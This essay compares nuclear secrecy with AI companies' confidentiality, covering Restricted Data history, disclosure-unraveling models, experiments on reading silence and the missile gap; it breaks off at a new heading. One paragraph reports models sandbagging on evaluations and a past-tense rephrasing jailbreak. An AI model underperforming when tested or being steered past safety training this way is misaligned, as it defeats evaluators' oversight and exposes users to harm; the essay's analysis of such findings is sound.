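# How secrecy distorts public assessment of dangerous AI capabilities

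## What is kept secret about nuclear weapons and about AI?

Most people have to judge the dangers of nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without seeing much of the evidence. Governments restrict it through classification, a legal limit on who may see a piece of information. Companies also withhold information by choice, by contract or under trade-secret law, a practice called proprietary confidentiality. An outsider is anyone who must judge the danger without access to the secret evidence, including most scientists, journalists, legislators and forecasters. Nuclear secrecy is more than eighty years old, so historians can now compare much of what outsiders believed with what the files contained. AI secrecy is recent and mostly the work of private firms. The nuclear record can therefore help show how secrecy distorts outsiders' judgement of AI, but only where the two cases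 are alike.

### How nuclear secrecy began

The American state had almost no system for keeping secrets before the 1940s (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, *Roundtable Review 15-11*, 2023), and the first people to keep nuclear secrets were physicists acting on their own. In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, to warn him that Americans were discussing whether to hold back publications (correspondence of Joliot and Szilard).

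The attempt failed, for reasons Weart reconstructed in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" The French heard nothing more for weeks, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a proper plan, under which physicists would send papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would pass among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists backed it, but Joliot turned it down, partly because an American news service had wrongly announced that a Washington laboratory had already made the discovery. Later in April he wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the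 question. By then his group had sent off an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Its publication helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

A year later, with German troops overrunning France, much the same plan succeeded. Under pressure from a senior colleague, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons and so would make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. According to Scientific Russia, the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that nuclear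 articles had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that the West was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Scientists also introduced compartmentalisation. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists working for the armed forces, ruled that nobody should receive more classified information than their task required. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that the committee's leaders wanted to convince the military that academics could keep a secret. The committee's secretary later judged the rigid version of the rule unnecessary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, enforced this "need to know" rule far more strictly. It delayed the project significantly at least once.

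After the war, Congress had to decide how much of the wartime secrecy to keep. The government had already published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report. A first draft of the law, written in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but the drafters could not draw a line between the two. Then news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves had leaked the news himself, as Wilson recounts in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of the subject. Without that leak, the strictest category of American secret might never have existed. The leak was an early case of selective disclosure, in which the holder of secret evidence releases only the part that suits him.

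The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Access required official permission, known as a security clearance, which was given only after the FBI had investigated the person's character, associations and loyalty and the Commission had found that access would not endanger the country. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people see only the information their work requires, so a physicist may know one component of a weapon in detail but have no access to information about the rest.

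Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but Quist describes Restricted Data as "born classified." Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never worked for the government. Such a person could in principle create Restricted Data and have no right to possess it. In 1950 the Commission had *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government last used its power over privately created information in 2001. Quist identifies the target as a laser method for separating isotopes.

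Courts have never fully tested this power. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing a description of the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance and little training in physics. Morland had worked from interviews with weapons scientists and from encyclopedia articles. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Current law, in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, keeps the category but requires officials to declassify whatever they can publish without "undue risk" to security. The stricter 1946 test allowed release only if publication would have no adverse effect on security.

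### Who holds the evidence on AI

Most of what outsiders cannot see about AI is secret because a company decided not to publish it; facts about AI are not classified from the moment they exist. Much of this unpublished information concerns what the company's models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems, can do.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do. In one common kind, the model has to break through the defences of a practice computer network. Developers report these tests and the risks they see in a document called a system card. Internal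 deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release, so outsiders may not know the model exists.

The words "in specific conditions" matter because a commercial model usually comes with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. A member of the public who asks for help with a weapon and gets a refusal learns about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying ability.

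Companies hold more of the secret information about AI than anyone else. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and others mostly do not: the data they trained on, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Some reasons for secrecy are good, such as protecting a model from theft, and some are less so, such as hiding the use of unlicensed data. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies. The AI company Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes its protections against misuse for weapons. It explained that the internal version had more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. Only the concern about helping attackers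 resembles the reason for nuclear secrecy, and readers cannot tell which of the three reasons explains a given redaction.

Governments hold their own test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic described giving American and British government testers models without safeguards, the design of its safeguards and a record of known vulnerabilities. Governments also have intelligence on foreign AI programmes and attacks. Under Executive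 Order 14409, the United States has a classified threshold for advanced cyber capability.

Contractors also know some of what AI companies keep secret. Companies pay outside firms and individual experts to write test questions, attack models before release and grade the models' answers. These contractors commonly sign nondisclosure agreements, which, if broadly worded, cover worrying test results as well as trade secrets.

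One project involved both kinds of secrecy. A private company cannot easily find out whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the people who could recognise a dangerous answer are not allowed to tell the company why it is dangerous. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a top secret setting. As Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes, the NNSA then gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that staff without security clearance could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program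 that flags suspicious conversations. In a preliminary test on invented conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, however, it flagged some harmless discussion of news from the Middle East.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, called the safeguard security theater. She argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to guard. The objection is reasonable, but Morland's case counts against it, since he got a long way toward the hydrogen bomb using public material. A detailed record of what the NNSA's testers got out of the model would settle the matter, but the public has the classifier's scores instead.

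### What outsiders try to judge, and what stops them

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is are often answering different questions: what systems can do now, what they will be able to do by a given date, or how likely harm is. Szilard's colleagues faced the same three questions about uranium in 1939. Experiments could show whether it could sustain a chain reaction, but physicists had to forecast when anyone could build a bomb. Joliot's group thought it was many years away, and Weart considers them entirely right about the bomb physicists then imagined, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. The group had not thought of separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, or of using plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. Whether Germany would build and drop a bomb depended on decisions in Berlin.

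A secret may be relevant to one of these questions and barely relevant to the others. An evaluation result is mainly evidence about present ability. Forecasting also requires evidence about spending, computing power and the pace of research. Even with more than 100 experts contributing, Bengio and colleagues found that progress could plausibly plateau, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. The likelihood of harm depends on who has access, what they want and how good the defences are. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those results concern the models' capabilities, not how many novices would try or how far they would get.

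Outsiders may also lack a fact for different reasons, and the physics of 1939 and 1940 has an example of each. Fermi had the carbon measurement, but it was hidden from German scientists.

Other facts are public but unnoticed. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made the element neptunium. This was the essential first step toward plutonium, and Szilard had just persuaded a Princeton physicist not to publish on plutonium as a route to the bomb. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection, but scientists as far away as Britain saw it at once and protested. Secrecy can make people more likely to overlook public facts. Wellerstein, in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), observed that most people still do not know the size of the American nuclear stockpile, which is public, because they assume that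 everything nuclear is secret and do not look it up. He also found that insiders are poor judges of what the public already knows.

Some facts are unknown to everyone. In the spring of 1939, the Columbia group put the number of neutrons per fission at about two, and the French put it at three to four. Even a spy with every file from both laboratories would not have known that the true value is about 2.5. Publishing secrets helps only when someone is hiding a fact. Otherwise, people have to notice the fact in material that is already available or do more research to discover it.

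### Where the comparison breaks down

The 1946 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The government also owned the bombs, and no outsider could buy one to test. By contrast, anyone with a subscription can probe an AI company's public models, and some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Outsiders can therefore check many claims about AI directly. They cannot test the models that companies keep internal, though, or repeat the work of developing a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

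Written information is also more useful on its own in the AI case. Wellerstein argued to D'Agostino that secrecy has rarely decided which countries got the bomb, because a design is useless without factories, materials and practised skill. He contrasted this with a computer virus, whose code is the finished technology. Model weights look much more like the virus. They need powerful computers to run, but someone who steals them has the working product. If so, the case for keeping weights secret is stronger than the case for many nuclear secrets ever was, though this doesn't mean that test results deserve the same protection.

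The most important difference for forecasting is how much the holders of the secrets know themselves. Instruments could measure a bomb's yield, the energy of its explosion, so an outsider's error about a weapon's power was roughly the difference between their guess and a figure the government had on file. When Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields in the 1990s, she was disclosing existing records, which showed that the government had never announced about a fifth of the tests. Many other nuclear questions, above all the chance of war, could never be settled by measurement.

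Even an AI developer's confidential assessment of what its model can do may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues write that some abilities emerge unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers also can't think of everything that users will try. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

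## Why would secrecy make outsiders' estimates too high or too low?

Suppose a developer's tests are accurate, but outsiders see only the results it chooses to publish. They can still learn something from what it publishes and what it leaves out. Whether they end up too worried or too relaxed depends largely on what the developer wants them to believe and how well they allow for that. Economists worked out the basic theory around 1980 with companies, customers and shareholders in mind, but it carries over to AI labs fairly easily.

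### Why silence ought to count as bad news

Suppose many labs have each tested a model, and each model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Every lab wants to look safe. Publishing is free and outsiders can check whatever a lab publishes, so a lab can hide its number but can't lie about it.

Suppose outsiders rate labs from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst, and at first assume that a silent lab is average, at 50. Labs below 50 then gain by publishing their numbers, which leaves only labs between 50 and 100 silent. Outsiders should now raise their estimate for silent labs to 75, which gives labs between 50 and 75 a reason to publish too. Once those labs publish, the estimate rises to 87.5. The process stops only when every lab except the very worst has published, and outsiders take any remaining silence to mean 100. Economists call this unraveling. CLS Blue Sky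 Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces the argument to Paul Milgrom's 1981 work, and Sanford Grossman published a version the same year.

Secrecy would hardly matter if AI labs behaved like this, but the conditions for it are hard to meet. Outsiders can't fully check published results for a model that a company keeps internal. Publishing can also do harm, because a detailed result may help an attacker. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Suppose publishing is as bad for a lab as looking 10 points more dangerous. Labs below 80 then publish, those above 80 don't, and outsiders who understand the situation estimate a silent lab's danger at 90.

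A laboratory's silence is evidence about what it found only if the laboratory could have chosen to publish. If the law bans publication of every result, good or bad, as it does with Restricted Data, silence tells outsiders nothing about the result, and the right estimate is 50.

### When the lab may have nothing to hide

The most useful explanation of why unraveling fails came from accounting. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts when releasing them would change the share price but not the earnings. In Dye's model, shareholders can't be sure that the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

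To apply it to the labs, suppose that each has tested its model with probability p = 0.75. Outsiders know this figure but not which labs have tested, and a lab can't prove that it hasn't. There will be a cut-off, t, below which a lab publishes and above which it hides the result. For the algebra it is easier to measure danger from 0 to 1. Silence can come about in two ways:

- With probability 1 − p the lab never tested, and its model's danger averages 1/2.
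- With probability p(1 − t) the lab tested and got a result above t. These results average (1 + t)/2.

Outsiders read silence as the weighted average of the two. A lab whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or hiding, so that average has to equal t:

[(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)] = t

This simplifies to pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p. With p = 0.75, t is two-thirds, or about 67 on the original scale.

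Out of 100 labs, then, 75 have tested their models. Fifty of them get results below 67 and publish, while the other 25 hide their results. The remaining 25 labs never tested. Outsiders see 50 silent labs and estimate a result of 67 for each. But the hidden results average 83 and the untested models average 50, so outsiders underestimate the first group by about 17 points and overestimate the second by about the same amount. These errors cancel across the 50 labs, but that doesn't help a regulator who has to decide about one of them.

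The balance changes with how common testing is:

| Chance that a lab has tested | Wary outsiders read silence as | Hidden results average | Share of silent labs hiding a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 59 | 79 | 29% |
| 75% | 67 | 83 | 50% |
| 90% | 76 | 88 | 68% |
| 99% | 91 | 95 | 90% |

As testing becomes routine, a lab gains less by hiding a bad result. This hurts the few labs that really haven't tested. When 99% of labs have tested, outsiders estimate the danger of the untested labs' models at 91, when the actual average is 50.

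These results assume that the public is suspicious of silence. If a naive public instead treated silence as uninformative and assumed a danger of 50, a lab's best policy would be to hide every result above 50, and the hidden results would average 75. Silent models, tested and untested together, would then average 65, which is 15 points above the public's estimate. The errors would no longer cancel, and across all 100 labs, including those that published, the public's estimate would average about 41 when the true average is 50. In this model, secrecy alone makes estimates less precise, but they are too low on average only when the public also misplaces its trust.

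A lab may also gain from seeming powerful, such as when it wants to attract investors. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, advertises the model's strength along with its risk. For such a lab, the errors in outsiders' estimates reverse direction. The lab publishes results above 33 and hides the rest, which average 17. When it publishes no result for a model, wary outsiders estimate the danger at 33, which is too high for models with hidden results and too low for untested ones. If the public is naive, the lab hides every result below 50, and the public estimates the average danger at 59 instead of 50.

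Outsiders therefore have to know whether a lab wants to look safe or powerful. Suppose they think a lab wants to look safe, and take its silence to mean a result of 67, but it really wants to look powerful and publishes only results above 67. Its hidden results average 33. Because outsiders wrongly suspect it of hiding high results, they overestimate the models it says nothing about, including the untested ones, by 28 points. That is nearly twice the naive public's error.

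Real labs probably want to look safe to regulators and powerful to investors, so a high score would please some readers and alarm others. As the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog piece suggests, a firm that is unsure what its audience prefers may find it safest to publish nothing. Outsiders then have very little idea whether the score was high or low.

The most direct way to detect selective disclosure is to wait until hidden results come out, for example through a court case or declassification, and compare them with what the holder published at the time. If the hidden results consistently show more danger than the published ones, the holder was playing down the danger, and if they consistently show less, it was exaggerating.

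Jung and Kwon point to a quicker sign of withholding. If investors learn bad news from another source and managers respond with information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers must have been withholding that information. In the worked example, suppose independent researchers show that a silent lab's model is at least 60. Wary outsiders now take the lab's silence to mean about 87, so a lab that has been withholding a result of 80 does better to publish it. An old test date on the newly published result would show that the lab had withheld it.

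### How people read silence in experiments

Experimenters can measure whether real people are closer to the wary public or the naive one. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the theory into a simple game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent, but can't lie. A receiver then reports the number if it was revealed, or guesses it if it wasn't. Senders earn more when the guess is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate. In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

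The senders revealed their good numbers and hid their bad ones. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders' predictions of those guesses were right on average, and senders hid more when they expected receivers to be more trusting.

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth ran a version of the game with 303 people at the University of Nottingham. Each person played 30 rounds without feedback, and each sender faced two receivers. In the basic version, senders revealed a 5 in 90% of cases, a 3 in 63% and a 2 in 27%. The numbers they hid averaged 1.96, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.26.

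Montero and Sheth then tried to make the receivers more suspicious. They let one group of receivers discuss each guess with a partner for up to a minute. They described the game to another group as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Guesses barely changed, and receivers still overestimated the hidden numbers by 0.27 and 0.37.

These errors are not large. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed about 3, so people went roughly 70% of the way from that guess to the right answer. The remaining gap of 0.3 would be 7 or 8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Senders also made mistakes. When receivers guess 2.26, a sender with a 3 should always reveal it, but senders hid more than a third of their 3s. A lab could make the same kind of mistake by hiding a fairly reassuring result, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

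The game leaves out Dye's complication, though, because everyone knows that the sender has a number. Outside the laboratory, people do wonder whether there is anything to disclose. In a 2019 survey that Montero and Sheth cite, 62% of respondents associated a missing hygiene sticker with poor hygiene, but 17% thought the business hadn't been inspected and 9% that it hadn't got round to putting the sticker up. *Mind The (Information) Gap*, a set of six marketing experiments, found that consumers failed to distinguish information that a seller had deliberately withheld from information that was missing for other reasons. Even when they noticed that the seller had withheld something on purpose, they guessed generously about what it was. I expect outsiders to be more naive about an AI lab than students were about a number from 1 to 5, because outsiders often don't know which tests exist.

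Extra public information doesn't always help. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the sender's number. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers' guesses about undisclosed numbers moved closer to the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without it. The loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, because the signal was then good enough to sway receivers but too noisy to replace the missing number. Many public AI benchmarks plausibly have this kind of moderate correlation with dangerous capabilities.

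*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* proposes that people may find it easier to work out why a sender hides some information when they watch the sender choose what to reveal about several attributes rather than one. A system card that reports a biology result but omits the cyber result would be an AI equivalent.

Researchers could test forecasters for this kind of naivety fairly easily by asking them to estimate a model's danger, telling them that the lab ran the relevant test but chose not to publish the result, and then asking again. If the forecasters know the lab wants to look safe and their estimate doesn't rise, they are treating the lab's silence as uninformative.

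### Why secret information seems better than it is

People who put too much trust in a lack of disclosure may also overvalue secret information once they hear of it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments, all about American foreign policy, in which people judged information to be better, and gave it more weight, because it was secret.

A press account, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), gives the details of the first two. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and used one good fact and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians to rate whether the United States should support him or her. The average rating was 2.53 out of 5 when the researchers described the bad fact as classified, and 3.01 when they described the good fact as classified.

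In the second experiment in *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013), 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. The State Department's paper supported American intervention, and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told each student that one of the two had been secret. Students rated the quality of the Council's paper 8 out of 11 if they thought it had been secret and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public. The third experiment also used a Council document and found the same preference. People also thought better of others' decisions when they were based on secret information.

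The overall effect is smaller than the Council paper's scores suggest. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, about half a point apart on an eleven-point scale. According to the paper, as Richey relates it, secret information is sometimes better, particularly where rivals are competing, so a student with no other way to judge a policy paper might reasonably take a secrecy stamp as a weak clue to its quality.

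Later research suggests that the effect depends on the audience. In a study of intelligence analysts, the classification label appears to have made no significant difference to how accurate they judged information to be (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*). Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, describes work by Victoria Parker and colleagues in which claims that information had been censored divided people along ideological lines instead of making the information more attractive to everyone.

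When the secrecy heuristic operates, it pushes estimates toward whatever the secret is supposed to contain. Outsiders will overestimate the danger if an official hints at frightening classified tests, and underestimate it if the hints are reassuring. Researchers can detect the effect by keeping a text the same and changing only whether it is labeled secret, as Travers and colleagues did. Declassification offers a rougher test. If a document contains exactly what officials had said, but people give the claim less weight once they can read it, then some of the claim's persuasiveness came from its secrecy.

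### What happens to evidence on its way out

Even an honest release can mislead, because the people who prepare it tend to cut the qualifications. An internal assessment might record that a model broke into a practice network in three attempts out of ten, with its safeguards removed and no defenders present. These conditions take up space and may reveal how the testers work, so the people preparing the release leave them out and report only that the model can attack computer networks. Outsiders then overestimate the danger. They may also underestimate it, for example when a company reports no sign that its model helps novices but omits that the test had very few participants.

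Public presentations leave even less room for expressing doubt. In a University of Chicago podcast, the political scientist Austin Carson describes Colin Powell's presentation of American intelligence on Iraq as a kind of theatre, with a script and a dozen staff. Comparing the internal and public versions of an assessment would show which caveats and dissents were lost. Anthropic's redacted safeguards report, for example, left out unfinished analyses, which may have contained some of the company's doubts.

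Leaks can mislead in a related way, because outsiders see a fragment without the rest of the file. A leaked diplomatic cable may record only one official's impression of one meeting. Yet after WikiLeaks published American cables, people who normally doubted American officials accepted those officials' private writings without question, according to The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013). People seldom risk their careers to leak a dull document, so unauthorised leaks probably exaggerate danger more often than they understate it. Leaked estimates helped create the belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that didn't exist.

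Officials also leak on purpose, and those leaks are biased toward their interests. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples about the use of military force. Statements from unnamed officials could raise support for using force by leading people to infer that the policy was succeeding. The way to check either kind of leak for bias is to compare the leaked item with the whole file and see whether it was typical.

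Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake, which affects insiders as much as outsiders. Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon could have corrected the mistaken German one. Outsiders who suspect a mistake in a classified assessment can sue for the evidence, but they rarely win. A scholar interviewed by the University of Chicago Law School put the success rate of disclosure suits involving national security at about 5 to 6 percent, and suggested that judges may themselves be subject to the secrecy heuristic.

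*The Blessings of Secrecy*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that secrecy can improve decisions because advisers speak more candidly in private. That is plausible for mistakes that an adviser has noticed but would be embarrassed to raise in public. But candor doesn't help with mistakes that none of the advisers is able to notice, and a small group with security clearances will have more of those.

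Uncorrected errors can make an estimate too high or too low, and they are the hardest of these distortions to find in an archive. Public beliefs and the secret file may agree because both are wrong, so a historian has to compare them with the weapon or the model itself. One sign of this distortion is an error that cleared experts miss for years and outside critics find soon after the file is opened.

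## When did nuclear secrecy make the public fear too much?

In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, a long lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In mid-1961 the Soviets had four ICBM launchers. The CIA has since released some 200 documents on this "missile gap", so readers can now compare what the public heard with what the secret estimates projected and what the Soviets had built.

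### The bomber gap

An earlier, smaller scare began at a Moscow air show in July 1955, where American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The next year's National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, projected that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. According to Fred Kaplan's account, which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, CIA economists undermined that figure with photographs of tail numbers. They found planes numbered 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none from 25 to 29. The factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten, as the Air Force had assumed.

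In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The pictures showed no Bison bombers, and the White House used them to turn down Air Force requests for more bombers. But when the CIA lowered its bomber estimates that November, it couldn't say why, and some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the cut to save money.

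Until the summer of 1956, the error came from Soviet secrecy and the Air Force's habit of assuming the worst about what it didn't know. After that, American classification did much to sustain the fear. Moscow already knew about the classified flights, because it had tracked the first ones on radar and protested within a week.

### How the missile gap grew

The Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then reused its old figure of 500 Soviet bombers as its figure for Soviet missiles, with no solid evidence.

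On 7 November 1957, the Security Resources Panel, a group of experts advising President Eisenhower on defence against nuclear attack, warned that American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable" to a missile strike, which it called "a late 1959 threat". Its report, known as the *Gaither Report* (1957), recommended expanding the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. Newspapers soon reported its alarming gist, but the government kept the text secret until 1973. Readers therefore missed a footnote in which the panel acknowledged that none of the figures for Soviet forces could be known precisely, though it thought their rough size was well established.

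In December 1957 the agencies projected that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By August 1958 they were more cautious, projecting that deployment could begin in 1959 and reach 100 missiles a year later, according to the briefing *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*. That month Senator John F. Kennedy adopted the word "gap" in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*.

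The columnist Joseph Alsop had published much higher numbers in July, based on American intelligence estimates. Phillips (1959) repeated them in *The Growing Missile Gap*. He added that Pentagon sources called them optimistic for the Soviets, but that there was every reason to expect the Soviets to meet them. The table compares Alsop's figures with the secret estimates and with Bird and Bird's later count of launchers.

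| Year | Alsop, July 1958 | Agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Agencies, June 1961 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 500 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 1,000 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| 1962 | 1,500 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| 1963 | 2,000 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

Alsop counted missiles, while the other columns show launchers at mid-year. The actual figure for 1960 may be too high, since the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* lists two deployed Soviet missiles at the end of that year. The United States had about forty operational ICBMs in 1961.

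By early 1960, the published numbers were no less accurate than the secret ones. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* forecast about 100 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, which was slightly closer to the truth than the top secret estimate. Publishing that estimate's headline figure would not have calmed the public.

Classification did hide how little evidence lay behind the figure. Phillips had told readers that the United States had located at least seven ICBM launching sites in western Russia. In April 1960 a secret review of about 95 suspected locations confirmed only one, the test range. In August the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the estimates, admitted in a briefing note that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that analysts would prefer to give no numbers.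 An annex to that June's estimate, CIA (1961), described the trends as "at best only dimly seen".

Some people with clearances knew little more than the public. Senators mostly heard the Air Force's figures and knew nothing of the dissents. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being generous. They didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

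### Why Eisenhower kept quiet

Eisenhower had seen the bomber gap vanish and didn't believe in the missile gap. But he kept quiet about the U-2 flights because they broke international law, he worried about how Americans would react, and he wanted to negotiate with the Soviets. In February 1959 his defence secretary urged more flights, arguing that critics in the Senate would believe only photographs. Eisenhower thought more flights would be too provocative during the Berlin crisis. A year later he feared that a lost plane could be displayed in Moscow and ruin his reputation for honesty just before a summit. The Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. Eisenhower lost his political credibility because of his silence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal* (1997).

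Eisenhower secretly had proof that the fear about bombers was exaggerated, but he didn't yet have it for missiles. The U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so its photographs couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile programme was mostly bluff. But it took until that summer for satellites to cover enough suspected sites to show that there was no large force. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

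Eisenhower could have released the number of Soviet missile tests, which was weaker evidence but still would have helped. Thomas Lanphier had an interest in a large Soviet threat because he worked for Convair, the company that made the American Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 he complained to Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that the agency was too relaxed and that its staff were hiding Soviet tests. An investigation confirmed that there had been only six. Lanphier replied that Convair needed about twenty tests before a missile was ready, so the CIA's estimate that the Soviets could deploy 100 by 1959 or 1960 had to be wrong. Over the next few months Dulles's staff reluctantly reached the same conclusion.

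Other engineers could have made the same calculation if they had known the number. Publishing it might have exposed the radar in Turkey that tracked the tests, but by January 1959 Phillips's article had already mentioned radar tracking from Turkey.

Official statements made matters worse. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told senators the Soviets might soon lead by 3 to 1, days after he had denied there was a missile gap. His figure compared what the Soviets *could* build with what the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960 his successor switched to what the Soviets probably *would* build. The gap shrank, and critics accused the administration of changing how it measured the gap.

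### Who was to blame for the error?

The causes overlap, so their shares won't add up to 100 percent. A better comparison is how much smaller the error would have been without each cause.

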